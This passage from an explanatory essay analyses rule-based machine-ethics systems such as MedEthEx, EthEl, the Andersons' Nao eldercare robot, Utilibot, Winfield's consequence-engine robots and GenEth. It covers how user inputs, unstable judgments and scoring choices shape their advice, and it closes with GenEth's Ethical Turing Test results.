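The experiment was not about refusals of treatment, so we can only guess how large any such effect would be in MedEthEx. But if a worker decides that she ought to respect a refusal and therefore describes it as fully autonomous, the program will return her own opinion. That result would give her no further reason to think she was right, although it might well feel like one.

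### Answers chosen for the verdict

Some users will deliberately skew their answers. A learned principle prevents them from changing a duty's importance to suit themselves, but they can still change how they describe the case.

Users can steer MedEthEx toward the answer they want fairly easily because it explains its advice. A busy worker who wants to accept a patient's refusal can report it as fully autonomous, and then no answer about harm or benefit changes the advice. A worker who wants to keep persuading the patient need only report that one condition for autonomy isn't met and that some harm could be prevented. In Jeremy, a user can raise an action's total by adding people, since each person entered as very likely to be very pleased adds 1.6.

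Explicit answers have an advantage over private intuition because other people can check them. If a worker has recorded that a patient felt no pressure from his family, a colleague can ask the patient. This works for factual answers but is less useful for judgments such as whether a fear is irrational.

### What honest users leave out

An honest user may still fail to give a program the information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots built on large language models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They studied diagnosis rather than ethics, but their experiment clearly separates the information a program receives from what it does with that information. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. The researchers gave the complete scenarios to three models and also asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through them, most with the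 help of one of the models and the rest with any other source they liked.

| Who identified a relevant medical condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the first drop came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread some messages, so the participants' omissions did not cause the whole drop.

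The second drop was larger. Participants often left out a correct condition that the model had suggested. The Andersons argued for building advisers partly because a human would make the final decision, but in this experiment participants lost more correct answers in making that decision than in exchanging information with the model. People in the control group, who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot.

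The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a user has forgotten to mention. MedEthEx should also lose less information than a chatbot, because its users are health workers and it asks them a fixed set of questions instead of relying on what they volunteer. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations about health, examines users who give incomplete context and users who ask leading questions, which can push a chatbot into agreeing with them. The fixed questions in MedEthEx also leave a worker no way to ask a leading one.

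The Andersons' test could not have revealed losses of this kind, because its 14 cases were already expressed as duty values and so it covered only the calculation. Simulated users might not have revealed them either. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients in place of human participants, the results were better than those with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

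### Different answers on different days

People also change their minds about hard cases, sometimes for no apparent reason. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, participants departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time when the choice was uncontroversial and 12% to 14% of the time when it was controversial. Participants in that study also had to confirm every choice, but they changed their answer in fewer than 2% of trials with repeated pairs, so a confirmation screen would do little to make the answers more consistent.

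Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. The latest answer is therefore not obviously the best one, because a participant may have thought harder about the problem or got tired of it.

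These experiments asked for verdicts, so they apply most directly to training the programs. MedEthEx learned from one verdict per case, so a trainer who answered differently on another day could have taught it a different rule. Ethicists may be steadier than survey participants, though, especially on cases where they agree. The evidence is less direct for users, who supply estimates instead of verdicts. But if each of the three judgments behind a MedEthEx case had an independent 10% chance of coming out differently on another day, the chance that at least one changed would be 1 - 0.9³, or about 27%.

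Users' estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, cites earlier research on economic preferences in which people showed different preferences when they chose between two options than when they filled in a missing value to make the options equal. A designer who asked Jeremy's users how many concerts would make up for a broken arm might get a different scale from one who asked them to choose between the two.

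### Ranges, checks and second opinions

A program could accept a range when the user is unsure. Suppose "somewhat likely" covers probabilities from 0.35 to 0.65 and "very likely" covers everything above that. The concert then scores between 0.7 and 1.3, and dinner between 0.65 and 1.0. Because the ranges overlap, the program should report that either option could be better. Reporting 1.0 against 0.8 would overstate the precision of the user's estimates.

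But the ranges grow quickly as more people are involved. If the figure for each of ten people could be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, the total could be wrong by 3, which is more than the gap between the options in many everyday decisions. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be nearer to 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95. But a user who is too optimistic about one person is probably too optimistic about the others, so the errors would cancel less than this.

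Another remedy is to change the answers one at a time and check whether the advice stays the same. MedEthEx's advice stays the same under every one-step change in only 2 of the 18 cases. In both, the refusal is fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent no harm and bring at most some benefit. A program that flagged the other 16 cases would warn users so often that they would soon ignore the warnings.

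It would be more useful to test only the answers that the worker doubts. In the case of the religious patient, the program could tell her to accept the refusal, but add that it would advise trying again if his belief were likely to change. She would then know what to talk to him about. But she would still have to recognise which answers are doubtful, and a worker whose moral views have shaped her answers may feel sure of them.

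Several people could also assess the same case separately. If each of three workers has a 15% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they share training and prejudices, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

A majority is also less helpful when the disagreement is moral. For one of the pairs Boerstler and colleagues used, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. Three nurses who disagree about whether a patient has heard a false rumour can ask him. But if they disagree about how much he must understand before his refusal is fully autonomous, a vote will produce a duty value without giving the outvoted nurse a reason to change her mind.

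## When the machine produces its own estimates

MedEthEx needs a person to answer its questions about every case. EthEl (Ethical Eldercare System) takes a doctor's answers to a few questions at the start, then adjusts the duty values itself as the hours pass. It also acts on the result by reminding a patient to take medication. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl calculates whether to notify an overseer, who would usually be the doctor.

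Other researchers have designed machines that do more of the estimating, either from vital signs or by simulating where each action would lead.

### What the doctor enters

Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, list what the doctor has to supply:

- the time to take the medication
- the most harm that could result from missing it
- the number of hours until the harm reaches that maximum
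- the most good the medication could do
- the number of hours until the patient has lost that benefit

EthEl uses the three duties from MedEthEx: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, give "none", "some" and "considerable" as example levels of harm. They say the change in duty values over time depends on the maximum effect and the number of hours it takes to occur. As time passes, the values for reminding go up and those for not reminding go down. EthEl issues a reminder once its principle favours reminding. If the patient disregards the reminder, the values for notifying the overseer begin to change in the same way.

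EthEl observes only the time and the patient's response. The doctor supplies the information about the drug, and the designers decide how the values change between the start and the maximum. The doctor also enters the harm that *could* occur, whereas MedEthEx users entered what was likely. The doctor would therefore have to enter "considerable" whether missing a tablet carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a stroke or was certain to cause one.

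### One dose, hour by hour

The simplest function is a straight line. If the maximum harm is M and it takes T hours to arrive, the harm level after t hours is

M × t / T

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A dose is due at noon. Missing it could cause considerable harm (2) after ten hours, and taking it would bring some benefit (1), which the patient loses completely after five hours. The levels for harm and lost benefit therefore both rise by 0.2 an hour. For each, reminding scores plus the level and waiting scores minus the level, so the differential is twice the level. For autonomy, suppose that reminding scores -1 and waiting +1, as when a doctor questions a decision that is not fully autonomous.

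| Time | Harm level | Benefit level | Remind minus wait (non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, -2 | Wait |
| 1 p.m. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, -2 | Wait |
| 2 p.m. | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, -2 | Wait |
| 3 p.m. | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2, -2 | Remind |

MedEthEx's third clause requires a non-maleficence differential of at least 1, and EthEl passes that threshold at 2.30. In general, harm triggers a reminder after T / 2M hours. If the doctor had entered "some" harm instead of "considerable", or twenty hours instead of ten, the reminder would have come after five hours instead of two and a half.

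Suppose the patient ignores the reminder at 3 p.m., and the count for notifying the overseer starts from zero then. The count reaches 0.6 at 6 p.m., and EthEl sends its report. By then the harm from the missed dose has reached 1.2 out of 2, and the patient has had no benefit left to gain since 5 p.m.

If the designers instead carried the count over from noon, notifying would have the same values as reminding, and EthEl would report the patient as soon as he ignored the first reminder. Nothing in the principle separates a reminder from a report, so the designers have to create the gap between them.

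### Can a reminder system use a doctor's principle?

EthEl uses the principle that MedEthEx learned from cases in which patients refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson justify this by equating notifying the overseer with a doctor trying again to change the patient's mind. In both situations, the same three duties apply and someone has to choose between respecting a patient's decision and protecting the patient.

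The analogy is weaker for reminders. Suppose a cream relieves an itch and missing it does no harm. The differentials for reminding are then -2 for autonomy, at most 0 for non-maleficence and at most 2 for beneficence. These values satisfy none of the four clauses, so EthEl would never remind the patient to use the cream. That was the right answer for MedEthEx, because the patient had refused a mildly useful drug and the doctor had to decide whether to argue. But EthEl's patient may have forgotten. A reminder would help him do what he already wants, so it is odd to count it against his autonomy.

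Scoring reminders as neutral for autonomy would not fix this. At noon all three differentials would be 0, so MedEthEx's second clause would favour both actions at once. The Andersons would need new training cases about people who forget.

A machine that emails an overseer also gives someone else information about the patient, which a doctor does not do by raising the subject with him again. Privacy is not among the three duties, except perhaps as part of autonomy. An advantage of reporting is that it leaves the real decision to the doctor, who can ask the patient why he refused and then face the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for.

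The most serious problem is with patients who have good reasons to refuse medication. The doctor doesn't enter whether a refusal is fully autonomous, so EthEl has to use the same autonomy values for everyone. If accepting a refusal scores +2 and notifying scores -1, the differential for notifying is -3 and the principle never allows a report, however dangerous the missed dose. If accepting scores +1, the principle allows reports, even about a patient whose religious beliefs forbid medication.

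The Andersons seem to have chosen the second option. In *Robot Be Good* they say that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The rule no longer includes MedEthEx's condition that the decision must be less than fully autonomous, although they assume that the patient is a competent adult.

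### A separate principle for reporting

The Andersons later trained a new principle for this dilemma with GenEth, the successor to MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print the result. Harm and autonomy now run only from -1 to +1, while benefit still runs from -2 to +2. Notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if its differentials meet any of these clauses:

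- harm at least 1, **or**
- benefit at least 3, **or**
- harm at least -1, benefit at least -3 and autonomy at least -1

Here a positive value for harm means the action prevents it. In the worked example, failing to notify scores -1 for harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying scores +1 for harm and -1 for autonomy. The differentials for notifying are therefore 2 for harm and -2 for autonomy, so the first clause applies and the robot should notify.

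The thresholds of 1 for harm and 3 for benefit are the same as in MedEthEx, which supports the original analogy to some extent. But unlike the new clauses, MedEthEx's clauses for harm and benefit also set a minimum for autonomy. The new scale can't record a fully autonomous refusal, because its highest value is +1. Any preventable harm therefore justifies a report, whatever the patient's reasons. One can defend this on the ground that a report is a small intrusion, but it is a moral judgment that the trainers made when they chose the scale and the cases.

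### Nao as a medication reminder

The first physical robot the Andersons gave an ethical principle was Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. They say Nao could find a patient, walk towards him, bring him the medication, talk to him in ordinary language and email the overseer when necessary. The duty values came from the doctor's entries, as in EthEl. To the Andersons' knowledge, Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

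This first demonstration covered only reminding, accepting a refusal and notifying. The same article describes an imaginary robot that spends a day in an assisted-living home, where it recharges its batteries, offers residents drinks, fetches a nurse for someone in distress and reminds a resident about his medication. The Andersons say this robot would need a more complicated principle. They report no trial of the real robot with patients.

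### Six actions and seven duties

A later version, which the Andersons developed with the roboticist Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, came closer to the imagined robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes six actions it can take: charge its battery, remind a patient, engage with a patient, warn a patient who refuses medication, notify an overseer or look for a task.

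The robot begins with ten perceptions, each of which is either true or false at a given moment. Two are about whether the battery is low or fully charged. Five are about medication: whether it is time for a reminder, whether the robot has reminded the patient, whether he has refused, whether the robot has warned him, and whether he has ignored the warning. The other three are that the patient has been immobile for a long time, that the robot has engaged him, and that there has been no interaction.

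From these perceptions the software fills in a table with a value for every duty under every action. In the example that Anderson and colleagues print, three of the duties (preventing harm, avoiding non-interaction and preventing immobility) have a value of 0 under every action. The values for the other four are:

| Duty | Remind | Charge | Look for a task | Engage | Warn | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
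| Honour commitments | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Stay ready | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 |

The principle ranks reminding first. Reminding is the only action that keeps a commitment, so the time for a reminder has presumably arrived. This removes the problem with the itch cream. The robot can remind a patient because someone has arranged the reminder, without waiting for harm to build up, and a reminder no longer counts against the patient's autonomy.

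The choice depends on the principle as well as the table. If every duty had the same weight, charging, reminding and looking for a task would all total -1 and tie for first place. Reminding scores two points higher on commitments than either alternative, but two points lower than charging on readiness and two points lower than looking for a task on doing good. The learned principle resolves both conflicts in favour of the commitment.

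Some of the values are surprising. Reminding a patient about his medication scores -1 for doing good, and only looking for a task scores +1. A programmer who thought medication does a patient good could enter +1 for reminding, which would raise its total to 1 and make it win even with equal weights. Notifying scores -2 for autonomy, so the team now regarded a report as a serious violation rather than just another attempt at persuasion. With that value, MedEthEx's clauses would never allow a report, because the autonomy differential would be -3 or lower.

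The sensors supply only the perceptions. People still decide whether and by how much a low battery makes charging more urgent, and how many minutes without movement count as "persistent immobility". Six actions and seven duties give 42 values to fill in, and a change in one perception may alter several of them. The robot will treat the same perceptions the same way every time, which is a practical advantage over asking a nurse, but it will also repeat any mistake in the coding.

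### How the robot ranks its actions

MedEthEx compared two actions, but a robot with six possible actions has to rank them. Anderson and Anderson sort the list by using the principle to compare two actions at a time. Equally preferable actions form a group, and the robot may choose any action from the top group. It sorts the list again each time it needs to decide what to do.

Sorting works only if the comparisons fit together. The Andersons describe the preference relation as transitive, but a set of learned thresholds doesn't guarantee that actions will fall neatly into groups. Take the published principle for notifying, and apply it to three actions that are the same except for autonomy:

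- A scores -1
- B scores 0
- C scores +1

A and B differ by one point. The last clause allows an autonomy differential of -1, so each is preferable to the other and they count as equal. The same is true of B and C. But C is two points above A, and A's differential of -2 meets none of the clauses, so C is strictly better. B belongs in the same group as A and in the same group as C, but A and C cannot share a group. A sorting program might return a different order depending on which pair it compares first.

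That principle was trained to choose between notifying and not notifying, so it never had to rank three actions. The robot's own principle may avoid the problem. But the example shows that a principle can agree with every training case and still fail to produce a ranking, so designers would have to check separately that it can produce one.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a system that was run both in simulation and on a real robot. The software could turn sensor readings into duty values, compare the actions and carry out the highest-ranked one, which was an advance on an adviser that needs someone to type in answers. A working robot does not show whether those values were the right ones.

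### A robot that estimates health

In all these systems, people decide in advance how each observation changes the duty values. In *The Utilibot Project*, Christopher Cloos (2005) proposed a household robot that would work out the probabilities for itself and choose whichever action was likely to do most for human well-being. Three planned versions, Utilibot 1.0 to 3.0, were to improve the ethical theory and the technology step by step.

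Cloos had an answer to the usual complaint that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an action. He said that utilitarianism states what makes an action right and need not be the procedure for choosing one. For the procedure he turned to decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

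This resembles Jeremy's sum, but the user would not have to choose likelihoods from three labels. Utilibot 1.0 would look after one person in a laboratory fitted out as a home. That person would fill in a detailed medical questionnaire and wear a device that transmitted heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would combine these readings in Bayesian networks, models that store how strongly one fact bears on another and update the probabilities as evidence comes in.

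In an example with invented figures, the user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a heart attack at a given moment. The heart monitor then shows a pattern that appears in 90% of heart attacks but only 1% of other cases. The pattern is 90 times as common in heart attacks, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 90:999, a probability of about 8%. The robot asks whether the user has crushing chest pain, and he says yes. If 60% of people having a heart attack would say yes, against 2% of others, and the two signs are independent, the odds rise another thirtyfold and the probability reaches about 73%.

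The robot has then produced an estimate that a user could not easily have typed in. But someone still has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with how good a rescue is, because the vital signs contain no information about that ratio. At 8%, calling an ambulance has the higher expected utility only if the benefit of a rescue is more than about 11 times the harm of a needless call.

Cloos also planned for ordinary chores. The robot would mop the floor when nobody was likely to walk across it, and it could ask the user whether he would be in the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. In an emergency it would call for help, send the vital signs to the hospital, and give oxygen and a chewable aspirin.

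The emergency actions that Cloos calls non-threatening include giving aspirin to someone who is having a stroke. But bleeding in the brain causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. A robot whose model had only one category for "stroke" could calculate the expected utility correctly and still harm the patient, so the designers' choice of categories matters as much as the probabilities.

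Cloos avoided Bentham's problem of measuring pleasure by identifying well-being with healthy functioning, which can be measured. But the pleasure of a glass of wine with friends might then show up only as a small change in heart rate. If a competent patient refused an ambulance, his refusal would count in this kind of calculation only insofar as it affected his health, so the robot would have no separate reason to respect it.

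### Simulating each action first

Other researchers built robots that predict consequences by running a simulation. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England describes a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby while the robot moves.

Suppose the robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight or turn right. Going straight would take it into the hole, and turning right would probably make it collide with the person. Standing still or turning left would keep the robot safe, but the person would fall in. The robot simulates all four actions. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous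 for the person, which here is turning right to block her way.

Unlike Jeremy's formula, this rule never trades the robot's safety against the person's. The robot's safety counts only when the choice doesn't affect the person's, so the designers don't need to decide how much weight to give each. They still need to decide that a collision is less dangerous than a fall.

Winfield and his colleagues tested the rule with a second robot in the role of the person. They marked an area of the floor as the hole and gave the first robot the hole's location. The second robot could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, the first robot left its own route, intercepted the second and then continued to its goal.

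The researchers then added another robot as a second person in danger, so that the rescuer could not easily save both. They deliberately gave it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought that ethicists should write such a rule. They ran the experiment 33 times:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| Rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| Rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

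The robot had time to save one of the two stand-ins in every run. In some runs it saved neither, because it started towards one, detected the other, turned round and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. In total the robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins, while a robot that always finished its first rescue would have saved at least 33.

Winfield's robot went wrong mainly because it reconsidered an almost equal choice too often, not because of its simulations. The two rescues were about equally good, so a tiny change in position could reverse the robot's choice. The Andersons' robot also sorts its actions again at every decision, so it could switch back and forth in the same way if two residents needed help at once. A designer could make a robot finish what it has started unless another action becomes better by some margin, but somebody would have to supply that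 number too.

These results show that a robot can sometimes prevent harm by predicting it, but not that it can make moral decisions in general, a distinction Winfield was careful to make. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the view that such a robot can consider consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, without being able to choose the right action all things considered. A promise would not affect the choices of Winfield's robot unless breaking it changed how safe someone was.

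### Turning a simulation into one score

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built the same idea into a Nao robot. They knew of only two earlier projects that had equipped real robots with moral principles, one by the Andersons, also using a Nao, and one by Winfield himself.

Their robot has an extra layer of software that checks possible behaviours before the robot carries them out. It works in four steps:

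1. The ordinary controller proposes several things the robot could do.
2. A simulation predicts what each would lead to, using models of the robot, the human and the world.
3. An evaluation module combines the predicted outcomes for the human and the robot into one score for desirability.
4. The controller uses the scores to select a behaviour or block it.

They tested it in four experiments on a floor of 3 by 2.5 metres, where overhead cameras tracked the robots. A second Nao played the human. Two tables marked possible destinations, and the researchers could designate one as dangerous. The "human" could order the first robot to go to either table. The extra layer enabled the first robot to keep the "human" from harm in these simple situations.

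Vanderelst and Winfield point out that the way the evaluation module combines the outcomes determines which ethical rules the robot follows. They used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which put preventing harm to humans first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot third. This ranking is easy to get wrong when turning it into a single score. Suppose keeping a human safe is worth 100 points, obeying an order 10 and protecting the robot 1. If each goal is either achieved or not, human safety always takes priority, because the other two together are worth only 11. But if safety comes in degrees, an action that makes a human 5% safer gains only 5 points, so the robot would obey an order worth 10 instead, contrary to Asimov's ranking.

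Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the model of the human is potentially the hardest part to build. They suggest that a simulation might eventually predict people's emotions as well as their movements. In their experiments, a robot with a known program played the human. It was much easier to predict than a real person, who might stop, argue or change her mind. They also told the robot being tested which place was dangerous. A home contains many dangers that nobody has marked, so a robot there would have to recognise harm before it could simulate it.

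Predicting movements is also not enough for many decisions. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses a model that would weigh a person's character, the quality of an action and its consequences, using data about the user to predict the consequences. In one of its examples, a stranger at the door might be an intruder or a neighbour who has heard a fall. A robot would need to judge the visitor's intentions before it could estimate the consequences of opening the door.

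### Language models as a source of estimates

A large language model could make estimates from a description of a case rather than from sensor readings, by choosing Jeremy's labels or answering MedEthEx's questions. An ordinary program would then do the arithmetic, so people could still inspect the labels and the rule that combined them. The user would have much less to type, and the model might also suggest affected people the user had forgotten.

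The wording of the description could affect the result. Suppose dinner scores 0.8, and an open-air concert scores 1.0 if it is "somewhat likely" to go ahead or 0.4 if "not very likely". A designer describes the same weather forecast in 20 different ways, and the model chooses "somewhat likely" 14 times and "not very likely" 6 times. Most of the answers favour the concert, but the average likelihood is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, which gives the concert an average score of 0.82. That is almost a tie with dinner, which the designer would not have seen from a single query.

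Repeating the question in this way would reveal unstable labels, but stable labels could still be wrong. A designer could check the likelihood labels against what later happened, and the pleasure labels by asking the people affected how they felt. Their answers would not show how to compare one person's pleasure with another's.

Respect for autonomy has no such check. If a nurse's notes say that a patient is "being stubborn", a model that reads them may underrate his reasons as the nurse did. Even with neutral notes, the model would have to apply some standard for how much understanding makes a refusal fully autonomous. If the designer states that standard in the instructions, people can at least read it and object. Otherwise, the model will still return a duty value, based on a standard that depends on its training.

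## GenEth and METHAD, tested against the judgments of ethicists

MedEthEx had three duties, each with a fixed scale. Its successor, GenEth, starts with no duties. An ethicist supplies them while entering cases, and the program prompts the ethicist for more whenever two cases contradict each other. The Andersons put the same questions to GenEth and to outside ethicists. A team in Munich later compared the answers of its own program, METHAD, with those of ethicists on a much wider range of medical cases.

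### How GenEth acquires its duties

According to *GENETH*, the program assumes only that actions have ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, and that there is a duty to minimise or maximise each one. The ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions. For each case, she states which action is right and which features the actions have. If the right action has a feature or the wrong one lacks it, GenEth infers a duty to maximise that feature. If the wrong action has a feature or the right one lacks it, GenEth infers a duty to minimise it.

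The Andersons tried GenEth on the question of whether the robot EthEl should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. In their first case, missing the dose would harm the patient, so EthEl should notify the overseer. GenEth inferred a duty to minimise harm, with values from -1 to +1.

In the second case, the drug would make the patient only slightly more comfortable, so the robot should not notify. Notifying was now wrong but brought a benefit, so GenEth inferred a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejected this, and the program changed it to a duty to maximise benefit. But the right action was then no better than the wrong one on any duty, so GenEth prompted the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist entered respect for autonomy.

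In the third case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, so the robot should notify. On the existing scale this case had the same values as the second one:

| Drug's effect | Notify (benefit, autonomy) | Do not notify (benefit, autonomy) | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more comfort | +1, -1 | -1, +1 | Do not notify |
| Debilitating symptoms vanish | +1, -1 | -1, +1 | Notify |

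No rule based on these values can produce both verdicts. When GenEth detects such a contradiction, it prompts the ethicist to change one of the verdicts or to find a difference between the cases, either a new feature or a greater degree of an existing one. Here the ethicist extended the scale for benefit to run from -2 to +2 and gave the third case the extreme values. That is why benefit has a longer scale than harm and autonomy in the Andersons' later principle for reporting refusals.

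A longer scale is not always enough to separate two cases. Suppose a patient does not respond to a reminder about a mildly useful drug. The overseer should know, although the benefit at stake is as small as in the second case. The ethicist needs a new feature to tell these cases apart, and the Andersons' later robot has a duty to avoid non-interaction.

Unlike MedEthEx's fixed scales, this procedure makes trainers explain their verdicts. The Andersons add that it can show ethicists who disagree whether they differ over the features, the degrees or the relative importance of the duties. But an ethicist can always remove a contradiction by adding a feature. One who would report a rude patient but not a polite one could make the two verdicts consistent by entering politeness as a feature. GenEth detects contradictions, but a person still has to judge whether the added feature matters morally.

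### The first four driving cases

The main example in *GENETH* is assisted driving. A driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated system can take control or leave the driver in control. The ethicist eventually enters five duties, all to be maximised: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

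The table gives the right action's duty differentials in the first four cases:

| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road | Take control | 0 | +2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | -2 | +2 |
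| 4. The driver, alone and unable to change lanes, brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | -2 | 0 | +4 |

In Case 1, for example, both actions prevent a collision (+1) and both leave the lane (-1), so these values cancel. Only autonomy differs.

GenEth learns from these cases by the same narrowing procedure as MedEthEx. After Case 1, the principle has a single condition for one action to be preferable to the other:

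autonomy ≥ -1

This gives the wrong answer in Case 2. Leaving the drifting driver in control is two points better for autonomy, so it meets the condition, and taking control does not. GenEth adds a minimum for staying in the lane, which excludes the wrong answer, and a second clause to cover the right one:

- lane ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1, **or**
- lane ≥ 1

Case 3 introduces two new duties, the speed limit and harm, but the principle stays the same because it already gives the right answer. It leaves the driver in control because of autonomy alone. The hospital doesn't affect the result, so the principle would also leave control with a driver who was speeding for fun.

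In Case 4, sudden braking would cause the vehicle behind to run into the car. The ethicist decides that the scales for collision and harm should now run from -2 to +2, so their differentials can reach 4 in either direction. The existing principle would leave the driver in control, which is wrong. GenEth adds a minimum for harm to the clause responsible and creates a third clause:

- lane ≥ 1, **or**
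- lane ≥ -1, autonomy ≥ -1 and harm ≥ -3, **or**
- collision ≥ 1

These four cases are not enough to produce a safe principle. Suppose somebody is standing in front of the car, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake. Compared with taking control, leaving the driver in control has differentials of 0 for lane, +2 for autonomy and -2 for harm. These meet the second clause, because -2 is above the minimum of -3. Taking control meets none of the clauses, so the car would let the driver hit the person.

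The Andersons' Case 6 is this pedestrian, and their Case 5 is a driver who is going far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. After all six cases, GenEth prefers an action that meets any of these clauses:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ -1
- lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all ≥ -1

Under this principle, the system takes control in the pedestrian case because of the third clause. But the principle can still contradict itself. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automated system could steer the car back. Taking control meets the first clause because it is better for staying in the lane, but leaving the driver in control meets the third because it is better for preventing harm. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do, and they expect further cases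 to refine the principle.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave ethicists the dilemmas that the program had answered and counted how often the ethicists chose the same action as the program. In Alan Turing's original proposal, by contrast, a judge questions a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, in each of which GenEth had learned a principle:

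- **Medication reminding:** whether to notify an overseer about a refusal.
- **Treatment reconsideration:** the dilemma from MedEthEx.
- **Search and rescue.**
- **Assisted driving.**

Each question described a case in words. About 60% came from the training cases and the rest were new. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases and two new ones: a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, and a driver braking for a bale of hay with no vehicle close behind.

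Five ethicists took the test, one of whom was the project's own ethicist.

| Ethicist | Answers that matched GenEth's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two outside ethicists, each | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| A third outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| A fourth outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| **Total** | **123 of 140** | **88%** |

Leaving out the project's ethicist, whose verdicts had helped to train the program, the total is 95 of 112, or 85%.

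The Andersons report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and the 17 dissenting answers were on the other 11. Since no question can have had more than two dissenters, six of the 11 must have had two and five must have had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissenters, and GenEth had a majority on them only because the project's ethicist agreed with it.

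GenEth's answers matched the majority of the outside ethicists on every question, so no other set of 28 answers would have matched more than 123 of the ethicists' 140. The remaining 12% comes from disagreement among the ethicists. If each question offered two actions, any two of them gave the same answer about 77% of the time on average, which is less often than their answers matched GenEth's.

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, GenEth perhaps should not have answered the six questions on which the outside ethicists were evenly divided, about a fifth of the test. The Andersons suggest that a later version might attach a degree of certainty to each clause, based on the size of the majority that agreed on its training cases.

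Of the four domains, the ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration. The Andersons find this unsurprising, because the domain is ethically sensitive and a machine is less likely to work in it. They also think people agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. That may be right, but they had begun with this dilemma on the assumption that medical ethicists agreed about it, and they asked outside ethicists only later.

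### What the questions had already settled

The ethicists read descriptions, while GenEth worked from duty values that people had entered. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that people generated GenEth's scenarios by hand. The test therefore does not show whether a machine could look at a road or a patient and work out which duties were involved, or to what degree.

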